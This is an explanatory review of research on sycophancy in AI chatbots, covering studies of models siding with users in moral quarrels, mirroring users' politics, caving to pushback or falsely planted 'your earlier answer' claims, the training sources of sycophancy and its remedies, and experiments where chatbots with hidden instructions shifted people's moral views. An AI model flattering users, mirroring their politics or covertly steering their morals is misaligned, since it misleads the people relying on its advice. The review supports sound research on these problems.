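Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models blamed narrators slightly more often when the narrators insisted that they did nothing wrong. Adding a short statement such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to AITA posts raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A model that simply deferred to users should have become more lenient.

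In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the post gave the same facts but ended with a claim of innocence instead of a question, three of the four switched to blaming him, and one called him "paternalistic".

Reports of what other people thought had a larger effect. When the narrator mentioned that others had blamed them, verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 points. This shift may be reasonable, because the opinions of people who know both parties are some evidence, though weak, about who was wrong.

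Retelling the story from a new point of view flipped about a quarter of verdicts. Models less often blamed only one party, whichever party it was, and more often blamed both or neither, so the retelling didn't simply turn them against the narrator either. This fits the small effect of third-person rewriting on the paired test. Models do favour users, but more because no one disputes their account and because of the habits of advice-giving than because models defer to whatever the user claims.

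### The app and the developer version

Nearly all of these tests send text through an API, which programmers use to build a model into their own software. Most people use an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, safety filters and memory. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) compared the two in November 2026. They gave four models 1,000 posts and 1,000 pairs from ELEPHANT through both routes, and submitted each prompt to the app three times in new conversations.

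| Model | All four measures, app | All four measures, developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four scored as more sycophantic in the app than in the developer version, but these totals include the measures that may penalise warmth. Companies may well make their apps friendlier, and ELEPHANT would count some of that friendliness as sycophancy.

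The paired test is again clearer, and it shows the models moving in opposite directions. ChatGPT cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in its app than through developer access. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of pairs through developer access but only 43.0% in its app, the largest difference in the study. The results were fairly stable, with the three app runs agreeing on 91.4% of pairs.

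Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, which consistent judgments could serve. But the developer version comes from the same Chinese company and had nearly twice the rate, which this explanation doesn't easily account for. A difference in hidden instructions or settings seems more likely, though the study could not identify the cause. Whatever the cause, a published score from developer access may differ greatly from what app users experience, in a direction that can't be predicted.

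### When the user's politics show

The user's side is obvious when they describe a quarrel, but on abortion or immigration a model may infer it from their politics. In 2022, Gabriel Simmons coined the term "moral mimicry" for an early version of this behavior. When a prompt gave a language model a liberal or conservative identity, the model justified its moral judgments in ways associated with that group.

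Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, extend the idea to "ideological mimicry", in which the model's own stance moves towards the politics a conversation signals. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. To test the effect of wording, they wrote each question in two versions that differ only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" versus "illegal immigrants". Models answered on a five-point scale or in free text, and model judges then placed the free-text answers on the same scale.

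Swapping the terms moved the average answer 0.74 points towards the side that uses them. Seven open-weight models ended up supporting the opposite side of the issue in 16.9% of comparisons, and three closed models did so in 4.2%.

The gap between open and closed models is less clear than those averages suggest. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of comparisons, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%, so nearly all of the closed models' multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna. The figure for open-weight models is also uncertain, because their free-text reversal rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the answers.

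Some of the movement may be reasonable, because "illegal immigrants" draws attention to a breach of the law and so slightly changes the question. A complete reversal is harder to defend on these grounds, since the policy being asked about stays the same.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave models a short biography of the user before an unchanged survey question. Race, gender, age and education had little effect on the answers, but stated ideology had a large effect. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Nobody had told the models to answer from the user's point of view, so this isn't steerable pluralism working as intended. A conservative and a liberal who ask Qwen the same question about abortion may each think that a neutral adviser leans toward their view.

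### When is mirroring a fault?

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in real conversations. The best evidence comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study that drew on 700,000 conversations people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. The researchers kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply depended more on interpretation than on fact. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. Claude models extracted the values each side expressed, summarized the task and classified how Claude had responded to the user's values.

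Claude strongly or mildly supported the user's values in 42.7% of these conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. In more than a third of the conversations, there was no user value to respond to. In the rest, Claude supported the user's values about 66% of the time, reframed them 10% and resisted them 8%. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical content, and reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships.

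Huang and colleagues define mirroring as the user and Claude expressing the same value, such as authenticity. Mirroring occurred in 20.1% of conversations in which Claude was supportive, 15.3% of those in which it reframed the user's values, and 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted.

The drop comes partly from the method. The instructions for finding Claude's values included looking for places where it endorsed the user's, so supportive replies would contain more matches. Many matches also have nothing to do with morality. Users often asked for clarity or professionalism, but Claude expressed clarity in roughly a sixth of all the conversations anyway, and professionalism in roughly a quarter. Authenticity, the users' most common value, came up most often when they wanted marketing copy, fiction or career materials. The 20.1% therefore shouldn't be read as a rate of moral sycophancy.

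The reframing figure shows that Claude can share a user's value while steering them towards a different view. Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring is responsiveness or sycophancy. Their counts aren't enough to decide between the two, because two people can share a value and disagree about what to do.

Suppose the user with the Saturday shift says that loyalty matters most to them, and Claude replies that loyalty is a good reason to keep the promise. Claude has mirrored the user's value but opposed their verdict, which is moral reframing and not a fault. Now suppose the user says they are trying to look after themselves better, and Claude replies that self-care comes first, so they should take the shift. This reply would also count as mirroring, but in adopting the user's value, Claude has left out the friend's claim.

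The paired test can be applied to reasons as well as verdicts. If the friend also asked about self-care, and Claude told them it meant insisting on the help they were promised, then Claude would be using self-care to justify whatever the asker wanted. Researchers can't check this in anonymised chat logs, because the friend's conversation, if there was one, isn't linked to the user's.

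## What makes a model give way to the user, and what reduces it?

Suppose a chatbot advises a user to keep the Saturday promise, and the user argues back. In July 2026, Wang and Koch tested how eight models respond to this kind of disagreement. How much a model shifted depended on how far the opposing view was from its own, who was said to hold that view, and whether anyone else took the model's side. But much of a model's readiness to agree is already present before the argument starts, because of how developers trained it and what their software puts in the prompt.

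### Near and distant views

The researchers used 78 dilemmas, from trolley problems to everyday conflicts. One is whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). For seven of the models, the researchers could read the probability of each answer directly. These probabilities aren't available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they sampled 20 answers instead. The probabilities show changes that can't be seen in the final answer, such as when a model still answers 5 but the probability of that answer has dropped from 90% to 60%.

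In the first experiment, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave a persuasive argument for a position on the other side of the scale. If *d* is the distance between the two positions and *M* is how far the model's average answer moved towards the new one, then

fraction of the gap closed = *M* / *d*.

Suppose a model's average answer to the promise question starts at 5. If a user argues for 3 and the model closes 45% of the two-point gap, its average falls to 4.1. If a user argues for 1 and the model closes 12% of the four-point gap, its average falls only to about 4.5.

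Six of the eight models roughly followed this pattern, closing 31% to 50% of the gap when the view was at most two points away and 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. The drop was statistically significant in five of the six. DeepSeek-V3.2 did the opposite, closing 4% of the gap to near views and 28% to distant ones. Qwen-2.5 closed about 40% whatever the distance.

These fractions overstate the models' resistance to distant views, because a distant view has a larger gap to close. GPT-5.4-mini closed 43% of the gap to near views and 24% of the gap to distant ones, which is about 0.9 points for a view two points away and 1.2 points for a view five points away. By the same rough calculation, Phi-4 and Qwen-3.7-Max moved about one point in both cases. Only GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly moved less for distant views. A user who takes an extreme position could therefore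 move some models as far as one who asks for a small concession.

Wang and Koch also ran the experiment on four of the models with 17 factual questions. Distance had no significant linear effect in three of them, and they conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment. The evidence for this is weak. The factual questions had only two possible answers, so it isn't clear what it means to argue for a 3 instead of a 1. Those three models also barely changed their answers to them, which left little for distance to affect.

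### Whose view is it?

In the second experiment, the prompt included a position that the model had not favoured and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. Another version instead told the model to consider the position when answering. The table shows how often five of the models then rated that position as more likely than their original answer.

| Model | "Your previous answer" | The user's previous answer | Another AI's previous answer | Instruction to consider it |
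|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% |

No model gave significantly more weight to the user's earlier answer than to its own supposed one, which is surprising if sycophancy is mainly deference to the user. In a follow-up on 20 dilemmas, the word "your" accounted for most of the effect. A user could exploit this by falsely telling a chatbot, "You said last week that it was fine to cancel", but this is much less effective on the newer models.

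The results in the last column are less reassuring about those models. GPT-5.4 mostly ignored a planted memory but adopted the memory's position 85% of the time when told to consider it. Models may read this instruction as a request to answer from that position, in which case they would be following an instruction rather than changing their judgment. The user may not be able to tell the difference, because the chatbot's answer changes either way.

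Models that had adopted a planted position often kept it even after the researchers gave them an argument for their original answer. Seven of the models kept it in 26% to 47% of these cases, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. So if a chatbot gives way early in a conversation, a good argument later may not restore its original answer.

### One ally is enough

The third experiment put a model in a discussion with three copies of itself, which argued for positions the researchers had assigned. The table shows how often the model's confidence in its first answer was below 50% after the discussion. The researchers did not test Claude Sonnet 4.5 here because of the cost.

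| Models | All three oppose it | Two oppose it, one supports it | All three support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five more capable models | 41.5% | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 | 91.5% | 69.1% | 25.9% |

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found something similar in people, who often went along with a unanimous group but resisted it when one other person dissented. The more capable models here were even steadier with one ally than with three. This is hard to explain as a response to evidence, since three allies should be at least as convincing as one.

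In a private chat, the user is usually the only person taking part, so the friend who needs help on Saturday can't object. A developer could have a second model argue the friend's side before the chatbot answers. Wang and Koch did not test this, and their group discussions used numbers on a scale instead of open-ended advice, so we can only guess that it would help.

### When giving way is reasonable

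A model that gives up a correct arithmetic answer because a user objects has made an error, but the Saturday case has no agreed answer to check against. A model that becomes less sure of its advice after a good argument may be doing what a thoughtful person would do. Never adjusting its view would also be a fault, especially if its first answer was a close call.

Why a model shifts its view matters more than how far it shifts. Wang and Koch argue that how close a view is, who holds it and how many people share it are not evidence. The claim about numbers seems too strong, because several friends who know both sides and judge independently do provide some evidence. But it's right for their experiment, where the "people" were copies of one model with assigned opinions.

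Their data provide only weak evidence on whether better arguments move models more. A model judge rated the arguments in the first experiment for persuasiveness, clarity and how well they fitted their target. Adding these ratings, along with length and emotional tone, explained only two to six percentage points more of the variation in how far models moved. But the arguments were all meant to persuade, so their quality may not have varied much. A better test would keep the distance fixed and compare a good reason with a bad one.

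### Long chats, debates and images

Wang and Koch gave their models one or two rounds of argument, but real conversations can go on much longer. They cite a 2025 study by Geng, Chen and colleagues, which found that the context built up over long exchanges shifts the beliefs models express. Unlike a change made in reply to one objection, this drift may not be something the user or developer can trace to a single message.

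*Synthetic Socratic Debates*, the 2025 study that had models judge dilemmas in assigned characters, found that the characters affected both the models' verdicts and persuasion in debates between them. A chatbot that changes its verdict after a debate may therefore have been swayed by its opponent's character rather than by a better case.

The image tests by Rabby and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of pressure alone, because the user disputes a verdict without adding evidence. Models that corrected more of their mistakes also tended to introduce more, which suggests that some models are easier to move in either direction. If so, training them to resist every objection would also prevent some useful corrections.

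### Which stage of training is responsible?

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference data, because people may choose the reply that flatters them. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, from November 2026, tests this explanation on three small models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table gives the average of four ELEPHANT rates, without subtracting the human rate. The rates cover validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

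| Model | Before fine-tuning | After example dialogues | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the rise had happened by the end of fine-tuning on example dialogues. The researchers also tested whether models agreed with a user's stated opinions and whether they abandoned correct answers about maths and medicine. In all nine combinations of model and test, the fine-tuned model's score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

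The table relies on the ELEPHANT measures, which can wrongly count ordinary warmth as sycophancy. A model that has learned to hold a conversation will sound more reassuring than one that has only learned to continue text.

The paired test, in which a model is given both sides of a quarrel, is harder to use here. Tülu 3 cleared both parties in 97.5% of pairs after fine-tuning and 99.7% at the end of training. But the fine-tuned model also cleared 95.2% of the posters whom the forum had blamed, so it was giving nearly everyone the same answer. SmolLM3's rate of clearing both parties fell from 71.0% to 47.0% after preference training. Part of that drop may come from an increase in replies without a usable verdict, which counted as non-sycophantic.

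The study also looked in the training data for the source of this tendency. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. The example dialogues used in fine-tuning and the preferred replies used in preference training triggered it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during fine-tuning. The four datasets that triggered it most were all fine-tuning datasets, and those about personas tended to score high. This suggests that fine-tuning may contribute more to the tendency, but the number of examples is a poor guide to their influence because preference training learns from the difference between two replies.

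### Do preference data reward sycophancy?

Cheng and colleagues compared the replies people preferred with those they rejected, using 1,445 advice questions from three preference datasets. Preferred replies validated the user more often (38% vs. 33%) and gave indirect advice more often (58% vs. 54%). Both differences were statistically significant but small, and there was no significant difference in how often replies accepted the user's framing.

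Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similarly weak preference in three datasets when they combined all topics. But the datasets differed on moral and interpersonal claims that the study's grader labelled invalid. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, the preferred reply was more agreeable 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. The margin was 3.4 points in Anthropic's dataset, which used crowd workers. In Community Alignment, which sampled people from five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points. How developers collect human preferences, and from whom, may therefore matter more than whether they use them at all.

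These findings don't conflict with *Don't Blame The Preferences*, because preference data can favour flattery slightly even if preference training adds little to a model that already flatters people. The training-stage results do contradict the stronger claim that preference training is the main cause, at least for these three models.

Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly. Large commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example dialogues used in fine-tuning, so the small models may have inherited a tendency to agree from people's earlier choices. The researchers acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, because the companies don't publish their full training data.

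### How neutral examples can teach a model to cave

Preference training can also make a model give way much more often, even without any flattering examples. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models multiple-choice questions about facts and then told them their correct answers were wrong. OLMo 3 changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning on dialogues and 32% of the time after preference training, while Tülu 3's rate fell slightly.

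OLMo 3's tendency to give way to users seems to come from which models wrote the replies in its preference data. In nearly half of that data, the large Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gives way to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Hardly any of the training examples show a user disputing a fact, and none of those show the model giving way. But training pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred writer from the rejected one, apparently including how easily it gives way.

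The researchers summarise the difference between the writers as

ln(*s*_preferred / *s*_rejected),

where each *s* is the rate at which that writer gives way. If both writers give way equally often, the result is ln(1) = 0. For OLMo 3's pair it is ln(22.5) ≈ 3.1, and swapping the writers makes it −3.1. Across 15 versions of the model trained with different pairs of writers, this number accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained model gave way.

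Swapping the writers was also the most convincing check. With the original labels, training on these pairs produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. Making the tiny model's replies the preferred ones reduced that to 0.6%. The swap isn't a practical fix, because the chatbot would learn to write like the tiny model, but a developer could look for two writers that differ in quality but not in how easily they give way. Deleting suspicious examples worked poorly because the signal was spread across the whole dataset.

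On the factual test in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, OLMo 3's rate of giving way rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% at the same stage of training. In this test, the user proposes a specific wrong answer and sometimes backs it with an invented citation, whereas Blank and colleagues mostly had the user say that the answer was wrong. OLMo 3 already gave way to the stronger pressure most of the time, which probably left less room for an increase. Neither test covers moral questions, so it is still unclear whether the choice of writers affects moral advice in the same way.

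Developers can also make a model more likely to give way to the user by training it with a model judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with such instructions, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 random values had mixed effects. A well-meant instruction can therefore reward agreement, but the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

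### What a user profile adds

Software can make a model more agreeable without further training by giving it information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement with an invented user. The messages covered moral questions, facts, the user's view of themselves, the user's work and the nature of AI. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

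All 14 models became more agreeable, but the increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The table also compares several controls with giving the model no extra information.

| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 points |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
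| A long conversation with personal content but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| The user's profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 points |

A profile makes a model more agreeable only when its details fit the person asking. In the control, another user's profile did not have this effect. But personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different user, so a matching profile isn't the only cause.

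The profile mattered less when a long conversation of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) separated it from the message. The technical conversation alone lowered agreement by 1.45 points, but agreement rose by 2.42 points when the profile came before it, so the profile still made a difference of 3.87 points. The profile added only 1.82 points when it came before a conversation with the same user, perhaps because that conversation already contained much of the same information.

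The size of the effect may not carry over to real chats, because the users were synthetic and every message was designed to invite agreement that the grader would count as unwarranted. Real profiles can also be patchy or out of date. The comparison between conditions is still useful, because the message stayed the same and only the information about the user changed. Even without a profile, the users who seemed least open to disagreement got the most inappropriate agreement, at 34.2% compared with 14.0% for those who seemed most open.

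### Asking the model to be less agreeable

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to be less validating or less indirect. When Cheng and colleagues tried this, the models stopped reassuring people even when reassurance was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" to the instruction didn't fix this. The models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every reply or to almost none.

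Asking GPT-4o for two opposing perspectives worked better against one fault, its tendency to accept the poster's framing. On posts where the forum had blamed the poster, GPT-4o had accepted that framing 34 percentage points more often than people did, and this instruction reduced the gap to 16 points. But someone who asks for help after a painful argument may not want two opposing perspectives on it.

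The table compares an instruction with the other remedies on the same kind of post. The validation and framing columns give the percentage-point difference from the human rate before and after the remedy, so values near zero are best. The last column gives the share of quarrels in which the model cleared both parties.

| Remedy and model | Validation | Framing | Clears both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
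| Instruction with "when appropriate", GPT-4o | 76 → 92 | 34 → −43 | n/a |
| Story retold in the third person, GPT-4o | 76 → 32 | 34 → 41 | 40% → 35% |
| Steering towards truthfulness, Llama 70B | 51 → 12 | 40 → 26 | 67% → 62% |
| Preference training against validation, Llama 8B | 58 → −3 | 35 → 23 | 68% → 10%* |
| Preference training against framing, Llama 8B | 58 → 40 | 35 → 41 | 68% → 0%* |

\* The trained model gave no usable verdict on most posts.

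Retelling the story in the third person made GPT-4o much less reassuring, but the model accepted the poster's assumptions slightly more often and still cleared both parties almost as often. Users can try this without technical help, though it is unlikely to replace the other person's account.

### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning can produce larger changes, but mostly in the tone of replies. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train Llama 8B to validate users only where people had done so, which brought its validation rate close to the human one. The same method barely affected framing, even when framing was the target. Training the model to avoid indirect advice may just make it tell each party more directly that they are right, since the share of quarrels in which it cleared both parties rose from 68% to 75%.

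The two starred results in the table look like successes only because missing verdicts don't count as clearing anyone. A more credible attempt used the *DailyDilemmas* data to train models towards particular values. The best of these models, which favoured responsibility, cleared both parties in 23% of quarrels. But it could answer only yes or no, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that gives full advice would improve as much.

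Steering towards truthfulness means adjusting a model's internal activity in a direction linked to true statements. It made Llama 70B much less validating but hardly changed how often it cleared both parties of blame. This makes sense if both one-sided stories are true but incomplete. Training on moral argument also left moral sycophancy almost unchanged in the Google DeepMind experiment, although the model's verdicts became more consistent.

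*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how often Qwen3-8B endorsed the user's action after training with ordinary preference optimization. The trained model endorsed only 8.4% of actions on a set of prompts where the researchers assumed it should always be critical. It still endorsed 89.4% on open-ended advice, where some actions deserve support, and the researchers judged that the method had failed. Their own method, pluralistic preference optimization, did significantly better on the first set of prompts.

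In training on open-ended advice, the model learned to tell preferred replies from rejected ones, as intended, but its own advice still didn't reach the target rate. It seems much easier to teach a model to criticise everyone than to criticise only people who are in the wrong. A test made up only of bad behaviour would miss this problem, so a remedy also needs testing on people who are in the right.

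### Limiting what the profile can do

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that software should sometimes leave out a user's profile, or summarise it differently, when a question calls for correction or disagreement. They did not test such a system, but their comparison of results with and without a profile gives a rough idea of the possible benefit, which would be large for GPT-4o Mini and almost nothing for Claude 4.6 Opus.

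Leaving out the whole profile can also make a chatbot's advice worse, because it removes relevant facts. Suppose the profile records that the user is behind on rent and thinks their friends ask too much of them. The rent is relevant to whether they should take the Saturday shift, while the complaint about friends mostly indicates which answer they would like. A filter could keep the first note and drop the second, but many notes will be harder to sort. For example, "Has been let down by this friend before" is relevant to whether the user should keep the promise, but it is also the user's own account of what happened.

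## Can talking to a chatbot change a person's moral judgment?

Chatbots can also influence their users' moral views. Since the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, researchers have shown people a chatbot's case for a moral view and then asked for their own. People often move towards the chatbot's view straight away, but it is much less certain that the change lasts. The researchers chose which view the chatbot defended, so these experiments differ from tests of chatbots that simply agree with the user, such as a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, and from tests of arguments tailored to the listener. The language models used date from 2022 to early 2025, so the results may understate how much current models can influence people.

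### Contradictory advice about a trolley

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and varying the wording slightly. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023).

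A week later, 1,851 Americans each read one of these answers, along with one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger in front of it. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others read that it came from a moral advisor.

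In both versions, people found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference.

The researchers then asked people how they would have judged without the advice, and 80% said they would have given the same answer. Many of them must have been wrong. The advice was assigned at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand and made similar guesses about how they would have judged without it. Instead, the guesses differed between the groups in much the same way as the judgments did. Fewer participants, 67%, said that other people would have judged the same without advice.

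The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether both arguments influenced people or only one did. The analysis also covered only the 767 people (41%) who could correctly say afterwards what the advice was and who gave it. The researchers had planned this exclusion in advance, but people who remember an argument may be the ones it affected most, so the effect on all readers was probably smaller. Participants also read a screenshot instead of talking to ChatGPT themselves.

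Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a comparison group in Japan. Of the 111 people in this group, who received no advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. Advice shifted other participants' answers in the switch version but had no significant effect in the bridge version. Ikeda suggests that logical arguments may not change a judgment based on a strong negative feeling, but this is hard to reconcile with the reversal that Krügel and colleagues found. Culture, the wording of the advice or chance could explain the difference. The comparison group came from an earlier, separate survey, so the test wasn't fully randomised.

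### Separating duty from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from moral duties and the other from overall consequences.

A person who approves of a harmful act that saves more lives may care a lot about saving lives, or may just not mind the harm very much. To tell these apart, the researchers used process dissociation, a method that psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. In ten "incongruent" dilemmas, the harmful act has the better overall result, so duty and consequences conflict. In ten "congruent" ones, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both are reasons to reject it.

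The method assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability *U*. When they don't, they follow the rule against harm with probability *D*, and otherwise they accept the harm. This gives

P(reject harm | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − *U*)*D*

and solving for the two unknowns gives

*U* = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

*D* = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − *U*).

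Suppose two people reject the harm in five of the ten incongruent dilemmas. A test with only those dilemmas would score them the same. But the first person rejects the harm in nine of the ten congruent dilemmas, and the second in only six. The first person's *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and their *D* is 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. The second person's *U* is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and their *D* is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The second person cares less about both duty and consequences and is more willing to accept harm.

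If someone judges every case by consequences, *U* is 1 and the formula for *D* divides by zero. The researchers had to exclude one such person from their first study and four from their second.

### Two weeks after the conversation

In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, in two or three exchanges on average, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. The scores in the table are standardised, so they can be negative.

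| Score | Chatbot argued from | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty (*D*) | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty (*D*) | Consequences | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences (*U*) | Duty | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences (*U*) | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Cohen's *d* measures the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Right after the conversations, *d* was 0.90 for duty and 0.98 for consequences. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.90 means that a random person from the group with the duty-based chatbot would score higher on duty than a random person from the other group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had no effect. Two weeks later, *d* had fallen to 0.53 for duty and 0.73 for consequences.

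The gap in duty scores shrank by about two-fifths in two weeks, and the gap in consequence scores by about a quarter. Lyu and colleagues call this "only slight decay" and take it as a sign of "deep internalization", but both descriptions seem too strong. The participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so someone could have remembered their answer about a particular dilemma without changing any general principle. The researchers could have checked this by adding new dilemmas to the last session.

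This study had no group without a chatbot either. People's scores might change only because they see the dilemmas again and think about them more. The two groups partly check each other, because each group's score hardly changed on the measure its chatbot wasn't targeting. But a third group would have shown how much of each change the chatbot caused. If repeating the dilemmas alone raised duty scores by 0.2 points, the duty-based chatbot would account for only 0.63 of the 0.83-point rise in its group. The consequence-based chatbot would have lowered duty scores by 0.25 points, even though the table shows almost no change in that group.

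### From dilemmas to policies

The second study, of 274 Americans, included a group without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the duty-based chatbot had higher duty scores (*d* = 0.77) and lower consequence scores (*d* = −0.75). Those who talked to the consequence-based chatbot had higher consequence scores (*d* = 0.67) and similar duty scores. This is the best evidence that both chatbots changed people's moral judgments, though it covers only the immediate effect.

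The participants then rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, on a scale from 1 to 7. The chatbots had not discussed any of these policies. For each policy, Lyu and colleagues estimated a chatbot's indirect effect by multiplying its effect on a moral score by the link between that score and support for the policy. The duty-based chatbot was associated, through higher duty scores, with significantly less agreement with 10 of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The largest effect was −0.52 points, on a policy of full freedom of choice on abortion. The consequence-based chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy through consequence scores.

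An indirect effect is weaker evidence than a difference in support between the groups, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the participants' moral scores. For example, a religious upbringing could make someone both stricter about harm and more opposed to abortion, and part of that link would then appear in the chatbot's estimated effect.

The duty-based chatbot apparently turned people against abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists, a combination that fits no single political outlook. Lyu and colleagues argue that people who think in terms of duty avoid responsibility for active changes, and all the policies were new. But the chatbot had just spent 20 dilemmas arguing that the proposed act was wrong, so people may simply have got into the habit of saying no. Proposing to keep an existing policy in half the questions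 would have helped separate the two explanations, because a preference for the status quo would have led people to say yes to those questions, while a habit would have led them to say no.

### Five-minute chats in Hong Kong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used shorter conversations and more ordinary misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight such acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

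In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and had hidden instructions to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. In the other four rounds, a different chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

| Round | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
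|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those right after the chat. The chats also had no consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

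Regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern without any persuasion. A very high or low rating is partly due to chance, such as a passing mood, so the person's next rating tends to be closer to average. The chatbot always pushed in the same direction, towards the middle of the scale. The neutral rounds in the table can't show whether regression occurred, because they combine high and low first ratings. Their average started near the middle, and any falls and rises would largely cancel out.

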